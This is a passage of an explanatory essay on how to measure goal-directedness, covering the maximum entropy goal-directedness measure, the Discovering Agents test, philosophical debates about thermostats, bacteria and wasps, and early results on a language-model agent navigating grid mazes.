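Orseau and colleagues asked whether a goal predicts a path better than a set of reflexes does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, uses an easier test. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the goal's predictions with a uniform guess, which gives every available choice the same probability. A uniform guess is easy to improve on, so a high score doesn't show that the goal predicts better than a good account of the mechanism would. But the observer doesn't have to list any reflexes, and she gets a degree of goal-directedness instead of a verdict.

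### The most random mouse of a given ability

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and steps left or right. The goal scores 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

An observer who predicts a perfect cheese-seeker suffers an infinite loss at the mouse's first mistake, so she needs a model of an imperfect one. She gets it from entropy, which measures how random a policy is (it is the average code length of the policy's own choices):

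1. She picks a level of competence, meaning an average score that some policy can reach.
2. Among all the policies with that average, she takes the one with the highest entropy. It does as well as required and is otherwise as random as possible, so she assumes nothing else about the mouse.
3. She does the same for every other level.
4. From the resulting policies, she chooses the one that best predicts the actual mouse.
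5. She subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

As a formula, the MEG of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *m* runs over the most random policy at each level of competence. The sum runs over the system's decisions, *d* is the choice it makes, *s* is the information it has and *n* is the number of options. E is the average when the system follows π.

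For a single decision, the most random policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The "rationality parameter" β sets how strongly the goal governs the choice. The model gives the mouse a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) of going to the cheese. If β is log 2, this is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which fits a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit.

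| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | minus infinite | 0.69 |

Unlike a fixed error rate, this rule makes large mistakes less likely than small ones. If a player has three moves with expected scores of 1, 0 and −5, and β is 1, the model gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002.

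If the system makes a series of choices, the observer works backwards from the last one, valuing each situation by both the utility still to come and the number of good ways of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in the standard setting where the system sees the full state of its world, each level of competence has exactly one most random policy, which β picks out. The observer raises β while the model does worse than the system and lowers it while the model does better, until the two perform equally well.

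### Two mice with the same average

The logarithm of the model's probability for a choice is β times the choice's expected utility, minus a term that is the same for every choice in that situation. When we average this over everything the mouse does, the result depends on the mouse's behaviour only through its average utility. (Over a series of choices, the terms for the later situations cancel.) So a mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 70 per cent when it is on the right has a MEG of 0.19, the same as one that finds it 80 per cent of the time on both sides. MEG converts a system's success at a goal into nats, according to how random a policy could be and still do as well.

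This makes it hard to tell a weak system that tries hard from a strong one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) that task performance is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness. Everitt had helped design MEG, but this paper instead measures how far a model uses the abilities it has.

Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, because the most random policy at each level of competence stays the same. If the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, and missing it −2 instead of −1, the best β halves and the score is still 0.19. A cruder method would fix β at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utilities would then raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behavior had not changed.

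A system that can't influence an outcome scores zero on any goal about it. All its policies then have the same average utility, so the only model left is the most random policy, a uniform guess. Goals that every behaviour serves equally, such as a reward of 1 at every step, score zero for the same reason. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that zero is the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and zero is the correct score because a maze without cheese provides none.

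The highest possible score is the sum of log *n* over the decisions. For a chess position with 30 legal moves, this is 3.4 nats (4.91 bits), which is how uncertain an opponent would be about the move if she knew only the rules. A system gets the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one, and an optimal system scores lower when more of its options are equally good. If the mouse could go in four directions and two of them were equally good, the best model would give each of those two a probability of one half, and a mouse that always found the cheese would score log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 nats instead of 1.39.

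A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 (last row of the table), because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that reliable failure is no more likely to be an accident than reliable success. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random. Without that sign, MEG treats a goal and its opposite alike, as the two-part code does in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so the score doesn't show which of the two the mouse has.

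### A walk beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. On 30% of moves, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

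They measured each policy in two ways. The first uses the grid's actual rewards as the goal. The second treats the goal as unknown and trains a small neural network, which assigns a utility to each square, to find the utility function that best predicts the policy. In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made a random move with probability ε.

| ε | MEG for the actual goal (nats) | MEG with the goal unknown (nats) |
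|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random. The first column is surprisingly low from the start. An optimal policy with a single goal square scored 37.8 in their other experiment, so occasional random moves seem to remove most of the evidence for the actual goal. This is probably because a random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward, and only average reward counts. The network could learn utilities that penalise such falls less, which would explain its much higher score.

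In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but they widened the goal from one square to two, three and four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual goal (nats) | MEG with the goal unknown (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so a more random policy can do equally well, and the actual goal predicts the agent's moves less precisely. The score for the actual goal therefore falls as the goal widens, except for a small rise from three squares to four. But the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves much better, and the score with the goal unknown stays high.

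When there was one goal square, searching over many goals predicted the system's choices less well than using the actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that training a network may not find the best utility function, so a score computed without knowing the goal is only a lower bound.

The second experiment also shows how MEG can pick the wrong goal. The agent's policy was optimal for all four squares, but the utility function that best predicted its choices made the agent seem to want only the nearest ones. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals lead to the same steps and get the same score. An observer could separate the first two by adding another piece, but there will always be a finer distinction that her maze doesn't test.

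### What counts as an outcome

Unlike the two-part code, MEG doesn't count the length of the goal's description. It can therefore score a mouse that makes a single choice between left and right, even though no description could be shorter than the one bit needed to record that choice. But MEG then needs another way to exclude trivial descriptions, so MacDermott and colleagues have the observer choose which variables the goal may mention, such as where the mouse ends up, and leave out the system's own actions.

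If she includes those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because she can invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does, like the one for the clock that fears missing a tick. This is why they think computing a language model's MEG with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and always picks the one it considers most probable. Each piece adds log 50,000 = 10.8 nats to the score, so a reply of 100 pieces scores about 1,080 nats, whether it is a careful plan or gibberish.

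Even among sensible variables, the score can depend on which ones the observer's model includes. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese and follows a smell that points the right way four times in five. If the model includes only the position of the cheese, the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19. If the model includes the smell, the mouse makes the best choice every time, given what it knows, and scores 0.69. Or suppose a robot always fetches the ball it is told to fetch, which is red half the time and blue the other half. A fixed preference for one colour doesn't predict its choices, so it scores zero if the goal can mention only the colour of the ball. It gets the maximum score if the goal can also mention the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals, because the observer may have measured the wrong variables.

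MEG also doesn't distinguish means from ends. If a system can affect one thing only by way of another, it provably scores at least as high on the means as on the end. The proof assigns each state of the means the average utility it leads to, so every policy does equally well on both. A commuter who walks to the station to catch a train will score at least as high on being at the station as on being on the train. This has a practical advantage, since evidence of a goal for next week will show up in how the system affects the world tomorrow, and the observer doesn't have to look further ahead.

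She must be able to run other policies in the mouse's environment, though. A record of the mouse's choices is not enough, because the model's policies depend on what would have happened if the mouse had chosen otherwise. The calculation may also take too long in large environments, so *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes an easier test, which checks whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few situations.

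Goal-directedness is harder to measure when there are several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. The methods that Rajcic and Søgaard review for solving such problems take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer could treat one mouse as a fixed part of the environment and measure the other, but her score would be out of date as soon as the first mouse learned something. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only records how well a formal model fits a system.

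### Moving the cheese

MEG covers only the situations a system actually meets. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always steps right, whatever it sees, scores 0.69 on the goal of getting cheese. If we start putting the cheese on the left half the time, the mouse's score drops to zero.

MacDermott and colleagues add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. For example, two mice might have policies that differ only at the first fork. One turns into a maze with 100 more forks and finds a crumb of cheese at each. The other turns into an empty room, where it makes 100 choices that don't matter. The first mouse scores 101 × 0.69, or about 70 nats, and the second about 0.7.

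*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. The paper's mouse also starts in the middle of three squares, but on ice. It slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it steps left, with probability 0.3. If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to step left. We can also make the cheese more likely to be on the left, and see whether the mouse changes its policy again.

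To work out what the mouse wants, we cut links in the chain from its step to its position to the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. It stops responding to where the cheese is only if its steps no longer affect its position, so the cheese is an end. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into an algorithm that takes the results of all such experiments and labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions. One of these is that every agent chooses the best policy after every change, which excludes a mouse that errs one time in five.

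They also criticise Orseau and colleagues for looking only at what a system actually does, giving the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The example is also a problem for MEG. If the rock could have had any of 100 sizes and only one of them blocks the pipe, its size scores log 100, or 4.6 nats, on the goal of stopping the water. But the rock won't grow if we widen the pipe, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

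Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat won't change its rule if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, when a program trained by reinforcement learning can no longer learn, its policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

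Their test can also reveal influence that a diagram of a system does not show. An earlier proposal, co-written by Everitt, was meant to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. But if engineers train that model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change its predictions, and so what the system recommends. By the test, the system is then adapting to its influence on people.

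MacDermott and Everitt, who had both worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticised it when they and their colleagues introduced MEG. Its algorithm finds an agent only if somebody has already marked certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's rule for choosing. One can draw the same mouse with or without these variables, so whether the algorithm finds an agent depends on the drawing. The test also gives only a yes or no, and they thought treating agency as a matter of degree was closer to Dennett's view. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless bases its account of "functional agency" on the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

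Kenton and colleagues admit that their labels depend on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves out a system's real goal, the algorithm will label whatever leads to it as the goal instead. The number of agents can also depend on the model. Some learning programs consist of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, but a coarser model contains only one. Abel and colleagues make this dependence their main claim, and extend it to the choice of what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting.

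Both methods could improve by looking inside the system, which might reveal the variables its goal involves. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to the hidden states of a neural network, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with an analysis of what the model represents internally. It would be simpler to recompute MEG after each change to the environment, which MacDermott and colleagues left to future work. The mouse that always steps right would score 0.69 while the cheese stayed on the right and zero once we started moving it, whereas a mouse that follows the cheese would score 0.69 in both cases.

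## Do thermostats and bacteria repay a goal description once their design is known?

We had to move the cheese to tell the mouse that follows it from the mouse that always steps right. Somebody who knew how the mice were built could have told them apart without an experiment. Dennett's design stance uses this kind of knowledge, but the formal work has mostly left it out. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside in a footnote, Biehl and Virgo do so in a parenthesis, and McGregor and colleagues relate their framework only to the physical and intentional stances. Yet engineers use the design stance to predict thermostats, and biologists use it to predict bacteria, so it is often the strongest rival to a goal description.

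Orseau and colleagues' device descriptions are already close to the design stance, since "turns right at every wall" describes what a device does without any physics. But their observer has to learn the triangle's rule from its path. Suppose instead that a program steers the triangle and the observer has read it. On the straight run to the magenta balloon, she can predict every move with certainty, so her prediction loss is zero, while the goal description still has a loss of 11.31 nats, or 16.3 bits. The goal description's predictive payoff therefore changes from +9.9 bits to −16.3 bits.

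When a design description is right in every detail, a goal description can only save words or computing time, or help with cases the design description doesn't cover.

### Two numbers against two numbers

Describing a thermostat by its goal may save few words, since "keep the room near the setting" is about as short as "heat if the room is below the setting". In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a slightly more realistic thermostat, whose switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70. We would naturally say that its goal is 68.

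The goal predicts the boiler's behavior poorly. A controller with the goal of keeping the room as close as possible to 68 would heat below 68 and stop above it. Bennett's thermostat heats from 66 to 70, then stays off until the room cools to 66. If the room warms and cools at steady rates, the goal predicts the boiler's state correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss.

She can repair the goal by adding that the thermostat dislikes switching, since frequent switching wears out a boiler. Suppose the room takes 20 minutes to warm by four degrees and 40 minutes to cool again, and that discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 68. For a suitable cost per switch, the best policy is to switch at exactly 66 and 70. She now predicts the boiler perfectly, but she has had to state two numbers, the ideal temperature and the cost of a switch. The rule also has two numbers, so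 the descriptions tie. (She needs the warming and cooling rates too, which the rule doesn't.)

The goal description and the switching rule stop predicting equally well if the surroundings change. Suppose the owner insulates the house, so that the room takes 80 minutes to cool instead of 40. The boiler would now switch less often, so a rational controller could keep the room closer to 68 by switching at about 66.3 and 69.7. The thermostat still switches at 66 and 70, so only the rule predicts its behavior correctly.

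### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, nevertheless defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats, though he admitted doing so "partly as a provocation". His thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, including its own beliefs. McCarthy agreed that we can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and called the intellectual benefit of ascribing them "modest".

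Dennett saw some benefit in attributing beliefs to thermostats because the beliefs stay the same across different designs. One thermostat may measure temperature with a bending metal strip and another with an electronic sensor, but both can believe that the room is too cold. Attributing this belief is simpler than describing each mechanism separately. However, it has no such advantage over the rule "heat if the room is below the setting", which also covers both designs and doesn't mention beliefs.

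His reasons are stronger for complicated machines. He argued that even someone with a complete program listing usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and that simulating the program may be a billion times too slow. His example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run somebody's program, perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn, or that his quota has run out. A repairer can test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside. So the intentional stance can still help predict a system whose design is known if the design is too long to work through or part of the system's state is hidden, but neither is true of a thermostat.

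McCarthy's own heating system shows what a richer controller would change. One day it was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a valve that had stuck open. Neither thermostat had a false belief, but the system could not detect that its command had failed. The household coped by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy pointed out that the system was physically able to do the same but lacked "the knowledge or the will". A better system would notice failures, report them and work around them.

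If such a controller has ten parts, each either working or broken, a table of its responses has to cover 1,024 combinations, so a description of its goal is far shorter than the table, as it was for the mouse on its grid. But a sensible designer would write a program that searches for a response that still works, and a description of that program would have to include what it searches for, so anyone who knows this design already knows the goal.

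Bennett turns this difference into a condition: a system has goals only if a single goal description covers its behaviour and no single mechanical generalisation does. An animal hunting a rabbit may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. We can predict that it will go after the rabbit somehow, but no one mechanism covers that range of behaviour. One mechanism does cover a thermostat's behaviour. When both kinds of description fit, Bennett holds that the goal description is false, which is a harsher view than Dennett's. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he recommends the condition to Dennett as a way to avoid "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

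Bennett also applies his test to animals. We naturally say that a chameleon flicks out its tongue because it wants the fly. Bennett thinks that if we learned that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" Donald Davidson, another philosopher, took this to mean that a creature could lose its goals when we discovered its mechanism. Bennett answered that the test depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether we know of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett replied that few people would feel sure of that if one kind of stimulus always set off one kind of movement, and that if many different clues set off the movement, the creature passes his test.

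His condition is vague about what counts as one mechanism, since he allows a mechanism to have a few adjustable parameters. He accepts that it is a matter of degree, with one mechanism at one end and thousands at the other. The two-part code gives a way to measure the degree, because each additional mechanism an observer has to describe adds bits to the rival description.

### Dretske's refusal

Fred Dretske rejected thermostats for a different reason. He wrote in 1999 that for a system to act purposefully, "thought must control behavior" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*). The system's thoughts must explain what it does, and it isn't enough for it to have thoughts and also act. His example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske objected that the plant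 would change colour whether or not the change attracted any.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out the theory behind this. An internal state of the system must be correlated with a feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at pellets and finds the red ones tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in the state correlated with red pellets, and it learns this because of that correlation. In Dretske's terms, the bird now acts on a belief that there are red pellets in front of it.

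A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches on the heat, but its manufacturer set up that connection, so the thermostat learned nothing. Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning when evolution or a designer could supply it. One reply is that thermostats and plants would count as agents if learning weren't required. Butlin finds this reply simple but unsatisfying, and suggests that requiring agents to have some independence from what their designers knew might work better.

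Dretske's test depends on a system's history, which a measure of predictive payoff cannot detect. A heater controller that learned by trial and error to switch on at 66 and off at 70, and has since stopped learning, would now behave exactly like Bennett's thermostat. Each description would predict one as well as the other, but only the controller could be acting on a belief.

The test also admits systems that one might want to exclude. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, passes. During training, it comes to label a picture "panda" when it is in a state correlated with pandas, and it does so because of that correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet pursues no goal, so he would also require that a system produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A game-playing program does this when it learns to make a move that scores nothing now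 but leads to a high score. AlexNet fails this requirement because its labels don't affect which picture comes next. A simple thermostat's commands affect the temperature it measures next, but it also fails, because it never learned to exploit this.

### How a bacterium finds food without steering

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a fairly straight line, called a run. When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, after which the cell sets off in a new, largely random direction. The cell can't control that direction, and it is too small to reliably compare chemical concentrations at its two ends.

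It climbs a chemical gradient by adjusting how often it tumbles:

1. Receptors on its surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. Binding makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA normally activates a protein called CheY, which makes the filaments reverse. With less active CheY, the cell tumbles less often.
4. So a cell that happens to be swimming towards more attractant keeps going for longer. Over many runs it drifts up the gradient.

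With only these parts, a cell in a place rich in aspartate would hardly ever tumble, because its receptors would always have plenty bound to them. But a second enzyme keeps attaching chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and a third removes them, working faster when CheA is active. When the concentration rises, CheA becomes less active, so fewer tags come off, and they build up until CheA returns to its original activity. The cell then tumbles at its usual rate despite the higher concentration. Biologists call this adaptation.

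The tags change slowly, so they act as a short memory. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall and colleagues gave single cells brief pulses of attractant and found that a cell in effect compares the concentration over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds or so before that. One sentence can therefore describe nearly all of the behaviour: *E. coli* tumbles about once a second, but less often if conditions have been improving.

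### What does "it seeks food" add?

"It seeks food" correctly implies that the cell should swim for longer when it is heading towards food. Suppose, using invented figures, that runs average 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. An observer records every tenth of a second whether the cell tumbles. If she knows only the overall rate of tumbling, she needs an average of 0.4022 bits per record. If she knows the goal and where the food is, and has fitted the two rates, she needs 0.3996. She saves only about 0.026 bits a second, or 15 bits in ten minutes, because the cell's behaviour is mostly random.

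The sentence about improving conditions saves an observer at least as much work as the goal description does, and it also gives correct predictions where the goal gives wrong ones. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. An observer who predicts from the goal has to count swimming towards the useless chemicals as a mistake. She can say that the cell takes them for food, but she knows which mistakes to expect only if she knows which molecules its receptors bind.

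A goal description carries over between species better than a design description does. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, attractants make CheA more active and active CheY keeps the cell swimming, the reverse of what happens in *E. coli*. An observer who assumed that the details of *E. coli* carried over would predict that *Bacillus* swims away from its food, while one who assumed only that bacteria seek food would be right about both species. As with McCarthy's thermostats, though, the sentence about improving conditions also covers both species without mentioning a goal.

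We can also use the goal to predict the cell's design instead of its next tumble, by asking what design would serve the goal best and assuming that evolution has produced it. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola did this in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* (2010) to explain why the cell responds positively to the most recent second and negatively to the seconds before. Climbing quickly and sensing the surroundings accurately require different responses, and the best response also depends on how the food is spread out. Celani and Vergassola therefore looked for the response that guarantees the highest minimum intake whatever the pattern of food. They found that it matches the measured response and is the only one that always does better than swimming without sensing anything. It also emerged when they simulated competing populations of bacteria.

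The goal description is useful here, since one short principle yields the shape of a whole curve. But the curve had been known for 24 years, and a principle that assumed steady gradients would have yielded a different one, so the theorists had some freedom to choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. The description isn't trivial, because they didn't copy the curve into the goal. It predicts and explains the cell's design, but it doesn't help anyone who already has the curve predict when the cell will tumble.

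Henry Mattingly and colleagues tested a different optimality claim in *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (2021). They derived the highest speed at which any cell could climb a gradient, given how fast it gains information about the concentration. They then measured that rate from signals inside single cells, and measured the cells' actual climbing speed by tracking them as they swam. The cells tumble on the basis of much less than the one bit needed to tell whether they are heading up or down the gradient, yet they climb at more than half the highest speed this information allows.

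So "it climbs as fast as it can, given what it knows" predicts the cell's speed to within a factor of two. This is the sort of bounded rationality that McGregor and colleagues hoped would separate good goal descriptions from trivial ones. But the goal yields a good prediction only in combination with the design, because the observer has to know how much information the cell has, and Mattingly's group got that number by measuring the mechanism. The observer couldn't have worked it out by assuming that the cell senses as well as physics permits, since the group found in a 2024 follow-up that the cells gain about a hundred times less information than an ideal sensor would get from the same molecules.

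### Forty trips to the burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the best-known case in which a goal description breaks down. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes in, apparently to check inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in, where her young will eat it. This looks like prudent care for offspring, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. In the version Dennett made famous in *Elbow Room* (1984), an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp checked the burrow every time.

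The goal and the routine predict the same behavior until somebody moves the cricket. After that, an observer who relies on the goal expects a sensible wasp to skip the inspection. Suppose this observer gives skipping a probability of 0.9 each time. The observer's log loss is then 3.3 bits whenever the wasp goes in to check, or 133 bits over forty trips. For an observer who gives the routine a probability of 0.9, the total is about 6 bits. The first observer could say that the wasp forgets having checked, which would make another inspection reasonable, but this is a fact about how the wasp is built, and the observer learned it by watching the routine.

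In a 2013 review called *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that endless repetition was never the standard result. Fabre had also met a group of wasps that pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trips. An observer would predict those wasps better from the goal than from a fixed routine. The anecdote is poor evidence that insects are automata, but it shows that an observer can distinguish pursuit of a goal from a fixed routine by interfering, and that the result may differ between groups of animals.

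Dennett thought stereotyped behaviour revealed no particular intelligence, and looked for intelligence in novel acts instead. Bennett replied that we cannot interpret a single act, however clever, unless it fits some generalisation about the animal. He thought the kind of generalisation mattered. If everything that triggers a behaviour shares a smell, or another feature the animal senses directly, the behaviour is a reflex, but if the triggers have in common only that each is evidence of food, we have reason to attribute a belief.

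### Fodor on paramecia, and a defence of bacteria

Fodor used a similar contrast in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). He was answering critics who said that if human behaviour has to be explained by mental representations, so does the behaviour of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. He replied that a paramecium responds only to properties that appear in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. A law can connect the light directly to the movement, which leaves nothing for a representation to explain. People also respond to properties that appear in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt. No sense organ detects crumpled shirts, so a person has to infer from colours and shapes that one is in front of her, and an inference needs representations of its premises and conclusion.

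When a single law links stimulus to response, a description without goals is bound to be short, so describing the system by its goal can save little. Adler's experiments place *E. coli* with the paramecium among such systems. The cell cannot detect whether something is food, only whether certain molecules bind to its receptors, and it follows those molecules even if they are useless. Block's drinks machine similarly seems to respond to dimes but actually responds to anything with a dime's size and weight.

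Fodor's criterion doesn't separate agents from other things, however. AlexNet responds to pictures of pandas, and there is no law about such pictures, so it would seem to have representations by his criterion, although Butlin denies that it has any goal. Fodor was asking which systems have mental representations, and someone could hold that bacteria have none but are still agents.

Fermín Fulda argues in *Natural Agency* (2017) that bacteria are agents even though they can't think. He believes philosophers have wrongly assumed that agency requires thought, so they must either treat a bacterium as a mere machine, which ignores how flexibly it adapts to its circumstances, or credit it with full cognition, even though it can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that people do. Fulda proposes that agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an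 organism's surroundings present. Bacteria have this capacity to a modest degree and people to a much greater one.

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether explanations that appeal to an organism's agency reduce to explanations that don't. For gradient climbing, they seem to. Fulda's case is stronger if we look at everything a bacterium does, because it has many mechanisms besides the one that controls tumbling, and a single goal may cover several of them. By Bennett's condition, covering several mechanisms is what begins to justify a goal description.

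Aidelberg and colleagues, in *Hierarchy of non-glucose sugars in Escherichia coli* (2014), gave *E. coli* every pair from a set of six sugars and measured how strongly the cells switched on the genes for using each one. The sugars formed a ranking in which higher sugars held back the genes for using lower ones, and the ranking followed how fast the cells grow on each sugar. Six sugars can be ranked in 720 ways, so specifying the ranking takes about 9.5 bits, which an observer saves by knowing the growth rates and assuming that the cell wants to grow fast.

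But Aidelberg and colleagues also found that one regulator, a protein that responds to a signalling molecule inside the cell, can account for the ranking quantitatively, so an observer who knows how it acts on each set of genes doesn't need the goal. The goal description was also wrong about some cells, which switched on the genes for two sugars at once, although a cell that wanted only to grow as fast as possible would use them one after the other. Aidelberg and colleagues suggested that the cells are also preparing for when the better sugar runs out. That is sensible for a bacterium, but they added this second goal after seeing the results, and it makes the goal description longer.

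## How well do goals predict what language-model agents do?

Biologists can check a goal description of *E. coli* against a mechanism that they largely understand. Nobody understands a large language model nearly as well. The model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Its builders know how they trained it, but they can't state the rules that the training produced. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Because so little is known about the agent's design, attributing a goal to it is more likely to improve predictions than attributing one to the thermostat was.

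The physical description is the model's weights. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 20 billion of them. As with the Go network, stating so many weights is worthwhile only if they are used to predict an enormous number of moves. An observer who has the weights can run a copy of the model instead, but only once she can write out the input, and an agent's later inputs depend on how its surroundings respond.

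The design description is that engineers trained the model to continue text and then rewarded it for answers that people or automatic checks approved. This description supports loose predictions, such as that the model will treat things the way people usually do in writing.

The intentional description attributes a goal to the model. Someone may have assigned that goal in the prompt, the text the model receives, or an observer may infer it from what the model does. MacDermott and colleagues warned that scoring a model's goals by the text it writes would reveal little, so it helps to give the model a task whose outcome is separate from its words, such as reaching a square on a grid.

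### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues placed GPT-OSS-20B in grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and told the model to reach a goal square. The model reasoned in words before each move, and the researchers checked whether the move lay on a shortest route. With no walls, every move did. As they added walls, the share of moves on a shortest route fell, to 66.6 per cent in full mazes. It also fell with grid size, from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest.

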